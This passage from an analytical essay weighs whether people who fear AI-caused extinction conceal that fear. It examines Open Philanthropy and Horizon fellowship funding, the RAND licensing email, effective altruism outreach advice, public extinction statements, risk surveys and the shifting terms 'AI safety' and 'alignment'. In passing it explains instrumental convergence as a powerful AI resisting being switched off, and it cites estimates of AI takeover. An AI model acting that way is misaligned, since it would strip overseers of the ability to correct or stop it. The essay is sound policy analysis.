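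Ng's accusation avoids this difficulty because it rests on how campaigners choose their messages. A message test can be evidence of intent even when the campaigner's beliefs are on record. But to make it a charge of concealment, he would have to name a group that ran such a test, dropped extinction from its case as a result, and let a particular audience believe that the new message was its whole reason.

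## Funding and staffing records

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics quoted in the article complained that the money drew attention to the wrong risks and that somebody was hiding its source. Neither complaint is quite the charge that advocates conceal a fear of extinction, but the same records are relevant to it.

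In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe the AI safety movement as an elite-led project close to a few major donors, and contrast it with mass movements. A movement without many voters behind it has to persuade officials directly, and one way is to supply their advisers.

### How a grant became a Senate adviser

The fellowship began as Open Philanthropy's own programme. In 2021 Open Philanthropy advertised for people interested in the long-term effects of AI, biotechnology and related technologies. For somebody who wanted to work in Congress, the route had five steps:

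1. Open Philanthropy planned to select the cohort in late 2021 from people who had applied by 15 September.
2. The congressional fellows would train full-time in Washington for three weeks, most of them in January 2022, and would draw pay from that point on.
3. They would then have three weeks to find an office. The programme would coach them and introduce them to hiring managers, but an office had to want them.
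4. They would join the office as full-time staff for 12 months, with a possible second year. The listed duties included preparing for hearings, educating members about technology and drafting legislation.
5. Open Philanthropy would pay some fellows directly, through a scholarship grant, and others through a think tank or partner organisation.

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for the first cohort, or about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, including running costs. The record lists every fellow and host. Ten fellows went to think tanks and similar organizations, such as the Brookings Institution, and five went to government, including one to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat.

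The people who ran the programme for Open Philanthropy then set up a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which took it over. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, explained the arrangement in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He had never run a non-profit and at first had no charitable status, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project and later gave Horizon grants to launch. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates $70,000.

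According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay the salaries of fellows who work on Capitol Hill or in federal agencies. The critics Bordelon quoted raised ethical objections, but none said that Horizon had broken the law.

By October 2023 Horizon had fellows in the offices of four senators who were influential on AI policy. Three of them, Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, were lieutenants on AI legislation to Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Their fellows worked on AI or biosecurity. The fourth senator, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, was proposing that companies should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September show Rounds's and Heinrich's fellows in the room.

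Two offices played down their fellows' influence. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided policy and senior aides always supervised the fellow. Young's spokesperson said his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's spokesperson did not respond. The records show that fellows worked in offices involved in drafting AI law, but they don't establish that a fellow wrote any particular clause.

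### Who paid for the later fellows

Of those four offices, only Heinrich's appears in the grant record for the first cohort. The other three fellows must have joined in a later cohort or moved from another host, so the familiar figure of nearly $3 million probably doesn't cover all of their pay. When Politico asked how much more Open Philanthropy had spent, the funder's spokesperson, Mike Levine, declined to give a number, saying it was still "in flux". Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's money still came from its first funder.

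Tax filings later identified some of Horizon's funders. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of it in 2023. Another $7.5 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust and $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, which let donors give money under the manager's name. A reader of the filings therefore can't tell who was behind nearly half of Horizon's money, or whether those donors share Open Philanthropy's worries.

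Some of Horizon's known supporters come from outside effective altruism. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation as supporters. Cause IQ, a database of non-profits, lists Michael Kratsios, who became Donald Trump's science adviser in 2025, as a Horizon board member. Zwetsloot also said that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. That rule is hard to check from outside, since donors can get what they want by choosing a programme whose fellows already agree with them.

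### The think-tank grants

Open Philanthropy spent far more on think tanks than on the first fellows. The table gives the sums Politico reported for three of the think tanks.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Before its launch in 2019 | $55 million | Launch of the centre |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Additional funding |
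| RAND Corporation | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on "potential risks from advanced AI" |
| RAND Corporation | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity research |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Several grants, one in 2020 | No total reported | Study of the dangers of advanced AI; the 2020 grant went to the work of Paul Scharre |

Jason Matheny connects two of the three. He was CSET's founding director, then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and then became chief executive of RAND, where he could spend both 2023 grants at his discretion. In September 2023 he also joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic. He has argued for licensing before the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*.

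The think tanks all denied that the money bought their conclusions. RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis. CSET said it chose its own research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised the present harms of AI. CNAS said it takes no institutional positions. But a funder can influence conclusions without dictating them, by choosing whom to fund. With $97 million, it can build a centre full of people who already think advanced AI is an important security problem, and those people can then do honest and independent work on it.

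In late 2022 Open Philanthropy also gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement on extinction, so these grants don't follow a pattern of paying people to avoid that word.

### Conflict of interest, and whose interest

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy is a charity, so his description depends on its close ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI policy grantmaking, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president.

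Levine replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. If he keeps that promise, he won't get richer from rules that favour Anthropic, though his foundation will have more to spend.

Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, argued that few companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it would entrench the largest ones. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would burden those large companies and leave smaller developers alone. Politico reports that many experts disputed this, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic had opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's opposition counts against the idea that licensing was Anthropic's secret plan and, slightly, against David Sacks's later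 charge of regulatory capture.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He asked for full disclosure of where the fellows come from. He compared the arrangement to a hypothetical one in which the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paid for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a seemingly independent foundation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said much the same: "It's all kind of hidden."

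Open Philanthropy had published biographies of the first 15 fellows, with their placements, and Horizon's website gave the background of later ones, so anyone who looked up Blumenthal's fellow could learn about the job at OpenAI. But in 2023 the public could not find out how much of a given fellow's salary came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and neither organisation would say. Skaggs was right that this information was missing, and Horizon could have published it.

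### The selection criteria

Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows hold a range of views on existential danger. Politico then found a Google document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. In it, the funder welcomed applicants who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-run effects of technology. It also said that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the sentence about shared interests.

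An older advertisement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, posted on the EA Forum in 2021, is more explicit. The programme's stated aim was to help grow the community of people working where US policy meets Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated work". Besides seniority, the post listed three main selection criteria. The first was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", followed by fitness for policy work and knowledge of technology. The call for applications on Open Philanthropy's own website used the milder phrase "long-term societal impacts".

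So the first cohort did face a test of outlook, and the organisers described it more frankly to effective altruists than to the public. This resembles the contrast Émile Torres drew between what longtermists write for insiders and what they write for everyone else. The later denials can still be true, though someone who read only them would not have guessed that the test had existed. Horizon may have dropped the test when it became independent, and Levine said only that Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, which is consistent with consultants having made the selections.

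Somebody may have removed the sentence to hide the test, or because the test was no longer in use. Finding out which would require Horizon's scoring sheets, or at least a comparison of the applicants it accepted and rejected. The history is still easy to find, which counts somewhat against a cover-up. The original call, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, remains on the funder's website under its new name, with a note that the funder no longer runs the programme.

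Even the 2021 test did not screen for fear of extinction. The programme also covered biosecurity, so an applicant who worried about engineered pandemics but thought AI takeover far-fetched could have passed honestly.

### The licensing email

On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico calls a well-known effective altruist, emailed several people at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed plan for licensing AI developers that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He added that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep "this document and attribution off the public internet".

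RAND confirmed the email. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that Alstott had wanted to keep the plan private "because it was not yet final", and that Open Philanthropy's grants had not affected RAND's recommendations.

The explanation is plausible, because policy researchers often circulate drafts, and a draft that leaks with RAND's name on it can look like RAND's official view. But the plan was finished enough to share with 40 people who help write laws. If a staffer had copied a paragraph into a bill, opponents of licensing would have had no chance to criticise the plan first, and voters would not have known where the paragraph came from. Whatever his reason, Alstott's request kept a lobbying effort out of public view.

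It is much weaker evidence that he hid a fear of extinction. The staffers had the plan and knew who had sent it, and Politico doesn't report that the reasons given in it were disguised. In September 2023 Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, biosecurity in particular. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott would be unlikely to have given that testimony if he wanted senators to think he cared only about ordinary product safety.

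### Complaints that they talk about extinction too much

Politico's second long report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, appeared around the end of 2023. In it, an anonymous biosecurity researcher calls the spread of effective altruists through Washington "an epic infiltration". Most of the behaviour the article describes is open, although the word "infiltration" suggests secrecy. Another researcher complains of being constantly confronted with the message about existential risk. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, says that effective altruists stand out in Washington for "talking about a whole different topic" and for raising the stakes as high as they can. Congressman Ted Lieu said of people in the tech industry who warn of existential threats, "I believe that they believe what they're saying."

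These complaints are evidence against a general policy of disguise. If staff and lobbyists had been presenting their fear of extinction as concern about fraud, critics would not have complained of hearing so much about extinction. An individual could still have hidden that fear, and the article describes 2023, when extinction was a popular topic. Advocates may have become more guarded after governments lost interest in the word "safety".

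The money could also push people to talk about catastrophe more than they wanted to. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic to win future Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats began long before its first Open Philanthropy grant and that it does not direct its work at existential threats. If Connell is right, some Washington experts sounded more alarmed than they were, the reverse of what the accusers allege.

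VentureBeat followed up in January 2024 by asking people outside the movement. Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Pentagon, said that officials there had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists arrived, and that anyone who thought they were "somehow being duped" was wrong. Beall was one of those officials and now runs a company that tests AI for the government, so he has a stake in the answer. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, thought neither effective altruism nor accelerationism was very helpful to AI policy. He invited anyone to try pushing an ideological agenda at RAND, saying it was "not set up to do that".

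VentureBeat also found that the movement's public statements had not reached Dan deBeaubien, who leads AI research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company near Washington. He had heard of effective altruism but thought it was more like an ethical AI organisation, and he did not seem to know how much its members worried about catastrophe. He was a busy specialist who had not read what effective altruists publish, and nobody had lied to him. A congressional aide could easily be in the same position.

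### Export controls and the fellows of 2025

Two years after Politico's first report, the Washington Examiner article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others had gone to the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

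Its main example is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists support controls on chip exports to China, partly because they fear what unsafe AI could do. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and Banks's office did not respond.

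In a case like this, a fellow who fears that superintelligence will cause human extinction could help a China hawk write a chip bill while talking only about the Chinese army. But the Examiner has no evidence about what this fellow believes or did. Hawks have their own reasons for restricting chips, so Banks might well have introduced the same bill with a different aide. The Examiner also cites a source close to Horizon who knew fellows sceptical of effective altruism, and notes that some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation and apocalyptic arguments about AI. Anyone who inferred these fellows' beliefs from their funder would be wrong.

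Horizon still recruits among effective altruists. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on the movement's job board, files the programme under "Global catastrophic risks". Horizon also recruits at universities. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) invites applications for placements from 2027, and says that fellows decide which hosts to approach and that the host supervises and directs all their work. This limits Horizon's control, though a fellow who already has firm convictions doesn't need instructions from Horizon to act on them.

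### What the other side spends

Companies that prefer fewer rules also spend heavily. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, accused Open Philanthropy of "covertly wielding influence", but also reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is about 24 times the grant for the first fellows. The comparison understates Open Philanthropy's relative spending on AI policy, because the companies' total covers lobbying on everything from tax to privacy, and the fellowship grant excludes Open Philanthropy's other grants, which came to $97 million for CSET alone. Hanson told Politico that the money for AI policy fellows and staff in particular was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of the effective altruists.

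Companies also pay for fellows. Levine and Zwetsloot both defended Horizon by pointing to older programmes, such as TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* reports that the programme placed 15 technologists in Congress in 2026. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies helped fund a group of AI fellows that the AAAS sent to Senate offices. Stretton's rule that fellows should stay away from their funder's interests would cover those fellows too.

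In 2025 Marc Andreessen's firm, a16z, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) with more than $100 million behind it. The group backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its spending shows that people who fear extinction are not the only source of outside money in AI policy, though it doesn't excuse gaps in Horizon's disclosures.

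### From a payment to a motive

These records are good evidence about institutions. They show that Open Philanthropy wanted people who shared its priorities to work in government, that it paid for some of them to get there, and that those people worked in offices that were writing AI law. Open Philanthropy's belief in existential risk is also clear. When Politico asked about that risk, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended the concern and said that he had "no desire to paper over" the disagreement among experts.

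The records are much less informative about a fellow. She may have applied because she feared extinction, knew about viruses, or wanted a job in the Senate. Evidence of what she told the senator would be in her memos or the memories of people in the room, not in a grant database. Her funder was public knowledge, but a senator could know that a Facebook billionaire paid his aide's salary and still have no idea what she thought AI might do.

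## The movement's own documents and public statements

People who fear that AI will cause human extinction have written about it at length, mostly on public websites. Some of them have also written advice on when not to mention it. Most of that advice is about how to present effective altruism to donors and students, and it dates from 2011 to 2018, before lawmakers took much interest in AI. Critics treat it as evidence that these people habitually conceal their views.

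### Two versions of effective altruism

Gleiberman (2023), then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, collected a large amount of this advice in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*. She drew on 4,836 texts that effective altruists and their organisations had put online. She interviewed nobody and stayed out of private chat groups, so she quotes only what people had chosen to publish.

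Gleiberman argues that effective altruism has had two versions from the beginning. The public version owes most to the philosopher Peter Singer and asks people to give money to charities with proven results, such as those that hand out mosquito nets. The core version puts existential risk first, above all the risk from AI. In her account, leaders used the public version to win trust and recruits, and then led some of the recruits to the core version in steps:

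1. Leaders define effective altruism in words that nobody objects to, such as "doing good" and "helping others".
2. They illustrate the words with examples about poverty, so a newcomer assumes that the movement exists to help the poor.
3. The newcomer accepts some general principles, for example that everyone's life matters equally.
4. In a student group or on a forum, she learns that the same principles favour people who are not yet born, and therefore work on AI.
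5. If she complains that the movement misled her, its leaders can reply that they only ever promised to do the most good.

Gleiberman shows how the same phrase can serve both versions:

| Phrase | What the public understands | What committed members mean |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they are born | People matter equally whenever they are born |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials of aid programmes | Calculations of expected value, often from subjective probabilities |
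| Openness to unusual ideas | Treating diarrhoea may do more good than a more appealing charity | Preventing an AI catastrophe may do more good than treating diarrhoea |
| The most pressing problems | Poverty, disease and factory farming | Unsafe AI, engineered diseases and technological stagnation |

Most philosophical arguments lead people from a familiar belief to a strange one, so doing this isn't deceptive in itself. One member whom Gleiberman quotes needed several years to accept longtermism but "never felt duped". To support her charge, Gleiberman has to show that leaders knew where the argument led and chose to hide it from newcomers.

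### The advice to keep quiet

The best evidence for the accusation is a 2011 exchange on Felicifia, a now-defunct forum for utilitarians. A high-school student had noticed that a new careers service, which later became 80,000 Hours, always talked about "lives saved" and never mentioned other causes. A pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, replied that this was "exactly the right thing" to do. The leader said the service should talk about lives saved in public, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk), and direct resources to that cause if a good opportunity arose.

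This reply meets more of the tests for concealment than anything else in the collection. The writer thought existential risk was important and deliberately favoured telling the public about something else. Knowing this would also have mattered to a donor who cared only about poverty. But the reply is the opinion of one person, whose identity Gleiberman knows but does not disclose, about a service that had barely started.

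Nirit Weiss-Blatt is much harsher in her Techdirt article on the movement's "brand management". She calls effective altruism a Trojan horse and claims that its founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. She relies heavily on Gleiberman's research and repeats many of the same quotations, so the two works rest largely on the same evidence. Several of the quotations look less damning in context.

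Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2013 that the parts of effective altruism unrelated to existential risk mattered only because they drew people towards "the actual plot". In 2015 he added that existential risk "cannot be the public face" of the movement. The first remark is dismissive of poverty work. Techdirt quotes the second without his next example, that helping animals could not be the public face either. In context, he was advising the movement to lead with its simplest cause and leave out everything that sounded odd. He had also spent his career warning about AI in public, which makes him an unlikely person to conceal that concern.

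Weiss-Blatt's conclusion quotes William MacAskill as writing in 2012 that relieving poverty "is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation". MacAskill had made this conditional, "if you take the arguments about x-risk seriously", and had also said that saving a life in a poor country was still a good thing to do. The condition is relevant to Gleiberman's accusation that MacAskill rewrote his own history. While promoting *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, MacAskill said that the idea of helping unknown future people had at first left him cold and that he had slowly come to accept it. The two statements are compatible, because a person can understand where an argument leads long before accepting it. Still, a reader in 2022 could easily have thought that existential risk was new to the movement, although MacAskill had been discussing it on forums since about 2010.

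Both critics also overstate a comment by Oliver Habryka, who managed grants for longtermist projects. They report that his only reason for supporting other causes was to protect the public's perception of the movement. His stated "primary reason" was that dropping those causes would "violate some implicit promises" to the outside world. He was arguing that the movement should keep its word, but his comment still gives the critics considerable support, because it implies that the movement's publicity had in effect made a promise about poverty.

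Scott Alexander is a harder case. He wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI risk charities, like himself, agreed they should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Whatever the context, this is advice to play down a belief because it would put people off. But Alexander did not follow it. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he complained that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, and listed prominent researchers who took the danger seriously. In *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), he defended the attention effective altruists gave to AI and said that less than a third of his own donations went to it. When a reader suggested AI was taking over the movement, he replied that concern about existential risk had been there since the beginning.

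Jonas Vollmer's remark about Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group he was involved with, is probably the most troubling for a donor. He wrote in 2018 that the group "prioritizes long-term future causes" but that raising money for poverty charities was much easier. A donor whose money reached the malaria charity she chose got what she paid for, but if her gift mainly helped to build support for another cause, she might reasonably have wanted to know that.

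Some members misunderstood the movement's priorities. Jan Kulveit, who ran a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, recalled discovering in 2016 that the movement's core cared mostly about the far future, although its public material was mostly about poverty. He agreed with the core, but said that "with some exaggeration" it resembled "a conspiracy or a church". Sam Hilton, a community organiser, felt that his careers adviser at 80,000 Hours had a hidden agenda to push him into AI. According to Gleiberman, even Singer apparently took his allies' interest in AI for a thought experiment. In his 2015 book, Singer described their arguments about existential risk but told readers who found them strange to "never mind".

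By 2019 people in the movement were giving different advice. A guide for members, quoted by Techdirt, still recommended starting with familiar causes but warned that mentioning only those "might be misleading". It told members to name a wide range of causes, including AI, even if they spent most of the conversation on one. The guide is evidence that earlier outreach had misled people and that somebody wanted to stop it.

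The claim that the founders intended the deception from the start is harder to believe. Carl Shulman, an influential effective altruist, pointed out in the comments on *Figure/Ground Illusions* that Open Philanthropy had just given $25 million to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households. It had given $1 million to a programme of AI safety research. If the concern for poverty was a front, the movement's main funder was spending far more on it than on AI safety. Gleiberman herself has "no doubt" that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good.

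A utilitarian may also have principled reasons not to state her final aim all the time. The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2024) discusses whether effective altruism is "esoteric", meaning that its own principles could give people reason not to promote it openly. He proposes that it is "partly esoteric", because doing the most good requires people to choose nearer aims and think about those instead. Someone who works on mosquito nets and rarely thinks about the ultimate theory isn't deceiving anybody, but she would be if she told donors that nets were the best choice under the theory when she thought AI research was.

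### From donors to voters and officials

The people in these documents hid, or considered hiding, how highly they ranked AI among good causes. None of those quoted above recommends telling officials that bioweapons are one's only fear, and 2011 advice on recruiting students doesn't show what anyone told a senator in 2023.

Rob Bensinger, who handled research communications at MIRI, came closest to setting out a plan for what later happened in Washington. In 2016 he wrote that if the aim were to have the right "public face", effective altruists would talk more about subjects between mosquito nets and AI, such as biosecurity. But he was questioning whether the movement should choose its topics that way, and thought it might do better early on to attract people who could examine strange ideas seriously.

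According to Gleiberman, newer introductions to effective altruism begin with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and add AI "almost as an afterthought". This is much closer to the accusation about policy vocabulary, because readers learn that the writer worries about AI but can't tell that it may be the writer's main worry.

Other members wanted to talk about extinction more. In 2022 Alexander argued that the word "longtermism" was a distraction, because AI might kill "you and everyone you know" within a normal lifetime. Another member, in a post titled "Simplify EA pitches to: Holy Shit, X-risk!", wanted to drop the moral philosophy altogether. MacAskill preferred to keep a "toolkit of memes", including both "existential risk" and "longtermism", and use whichever suited the listener. Gleiberman is right that this proves the leaders cared about what worked, but MacAskill limited the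 toolkit to ideas "that we believe", and choosing among sincere reasons is a milder practice than inventing one.

### The extinction statement and later warnings

By the spring of 2023, people who feared extinction were saying so to a very large audience. In March, Yudkowsky published an essay in *Time* magazine predicting that everyone on Earth would die if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, which calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" and compares the task to preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

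The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Congressman Ted Lieu also signed. A legislator who later met any of the signatories could have already learned of their concern about extinction from a newspaper.

The statement doesn't give a probability, so a person who put the risk at 1% could sign next to someone who expected AI to cause extinction. It also proposes no law. It is strong evidence against the charge that the signatories hid a fear of extinction, but it doesn't show what they hoped a particular bill would lead to.

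Talking about extinction also seems to have become easier. *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023), a short blog post of 10 May, welcomes how it was "suddenly okay" to discuss the danger after the March letter calling for a pause and Yudkowsky's response to it. This suggests that at least some people had felt unable to speak openly before. The post adds that it still feels strange to talk about stakes higher than the death of all humans. So its writer had become comfortable discussing extinction, but not the larger claims about the future that Émile Torres thinks longtermists keep from the public.

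Some people have made their estimates of the risk public, often under the name "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Hinton has put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published estimates for several outcomes, including a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. These estimates were already public when the US AI Safety Institute made him its head of AI safety a year later, although an official who remembered only the 46% figure might have mistaken it for his estimate of extinction.

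The open warnings of 2026 included Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and a briefing of the UN Security Council in September. Somebody could want to control the pace of AI development for fear of hackers or unemployment, so asking for this isn't in itself a statement about extinction. But anyone who asks for it in public has admitted to wanting to slow AI down, which accelerationists suspect advocates of hiding.

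### What members and researchers believe

People can hide a fear of extinction only if they have one, so it matters how many people in these groups expect a catastrophe. The early surveys of effective altruists are useful only as history. Alexander reports that of 813 people in the latest survey available in 2015, 211 had given to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI. He thought even these figures exaggerated the interest in AI, because websites about AI risk had done the most to publicise the survey. Among the ten causes the survey asked about, global poverty came first and AI risk fifth.

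The ranking probably understated concern about the future, because the survey listed AI, other existential risks and the far future as separate options. But most members in 2015 were plainly not AI campaigners pretending to care about malaria, and if anyone was pretending, it was some of the leaders. The movement's 2017 survey described newcomers as typically starting with poverty and becoming more interested in AI as they learned more, which fits both Gleiberman's account of recruitment and ordinary persuasion.

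In 2021 Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median answer was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Such a future could be one in which everybody survives, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. With so few replies, it is also only a rough guide to what safety researchers believed even in 2021.

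Researchers outside that circle are less worried, but many take the danger seriously. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

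A 2022 forecasting tournament asked specifically about extinction and produced lower estimates. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at about 0.4%. Because these estimates differ, it is unsafe to infer what a lobbyist believes from her job.

In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, most agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument that a powerful AI would resist being switched off whatever its goal. This suggests that some technical experts barely know the argument. Many can therefore say "catastrophic risk" without having a theory of AI takeover in mind.

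### Who changed the meaning of "AI safety"?

In a January 2025 Palladium essay, Ben Landau-Taylor gives a history of the vocabulary that is almost the reverse of the accusers' version. In his account, people who feared extinction had the most sophisticated arguments and support from famous scientists, and groups worried about misinformation or biased algorithms adopted the name "AI safety" to gain some of that authority. To avoid a public fight or a misunderstanding, the original advocates switched to "AI alignment", and outsiders took that name as well.

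Landau-Taylor defends these advocates here even though he calls them "AI Doomers", thinks their strategy is hopeless, and sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon.

David Krueger, a member of the movement who was a founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, remembers it differently. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015 and sees it as an effort to make work on existential risk respectable by including problems such as how to stop self-driving cars from crashing. At about the same time, others began to use "alignment" for the narrower problem of a superintelligent system going rogue. Later, some researchers promoted the term "AI existential safety" to restore the focus on existential risk.

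Krueger's account supports the accusers more than Landau-Taylor's does. If he is right, people who feared extinction deliberately chose a name that also covered smaller worries because those were easier to defend. This is his own view of their motives, and he doesn't quote anyone who made the decision. But he has less reason than Landau-Taylor to invent an unflattering story about the movement. The two accounts are partly compatible, since insiders may have widened the name to gain allies and then found that the allies outnumbered them.

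The broader meaning of "AI safety" attracted people who didn't share the original fear. Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at the institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI *existential* safety researcher. More recently, a researcher told Krueger that he worked on alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same researcher might have said the opposite five years earlier. So a listener can't reliably infer fear of extinction from either "safety" or "alignment".

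Yudkowsky tried to solve the problem with a name that nobody else would want to use. Palladium credits him with coining "AI notkilleveryoneism" for the work of ensuring that AI does not kill everyone. By March 2023 the term had appeared on his own institute's website, where MIRI (2023) introduced a post about "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)". The explanation in brackets suggests that even there some readers did not know the term.

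The name states the fear of extinction openly, but it never became popular. One explanation is that most advocates found it embarrassing or feared that officials would laugh, which would support the view that they soften their message. Another is that the name is clumsy and doesn't suit people who think AI might take power and leave most people alive. According to Landau-Taylor, the movement still has no name that its members agree on, and "doomer" survives mainly because everybody knows what it means.

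### Which audiences heard about extinction

The technology industry was the first to hear the movement's message. Landau-Taylor recounts that Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, had given money to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. He also says that Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of machine intelligence explicitly inspired the founders of OpenAI. Landau-Taylor thinks the movement's mistake was spreading its message to people who then built the machines.

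Forum readers and committed effective altruists also heard about the fear of extinction early, usually in blunter terms than the public did. Many donors and students who came to the movement through mosquito-net charities did not, at least before about 2016, when 80,000 Hours began to put AI at the top of its list of the world's problems. There is good evidence of concealment from these donors and students, although it concerns charity, not legislation.

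People who were busy with other things could miss the subject for much longer. Häggström recalls Scott Aaronson admitting in November 2022 that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. When he said this, he had already taken leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI.

After May 2023, anyone who followed the news had a fair chance of learning that prominent researchers feared extinction. Members of Congress also heard this in testimony, but they were less likely to learn which movement a given adviser belonged to. *the soul of ea is in trouble*, a post on the EA Forum, complains that people who used to avoid drawing attention to effective altruism now disparage it. An adviser could disparage the movement and still be open about fearing extinction, or could conceal both the fear and the affiliation.

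The public statements show much less about what state legislators heard when they considered a particular proposal. The evidence for that is in the proposal's text, the hearings and the arguments its supporters made.

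## One bill followed through: California's SB 1047

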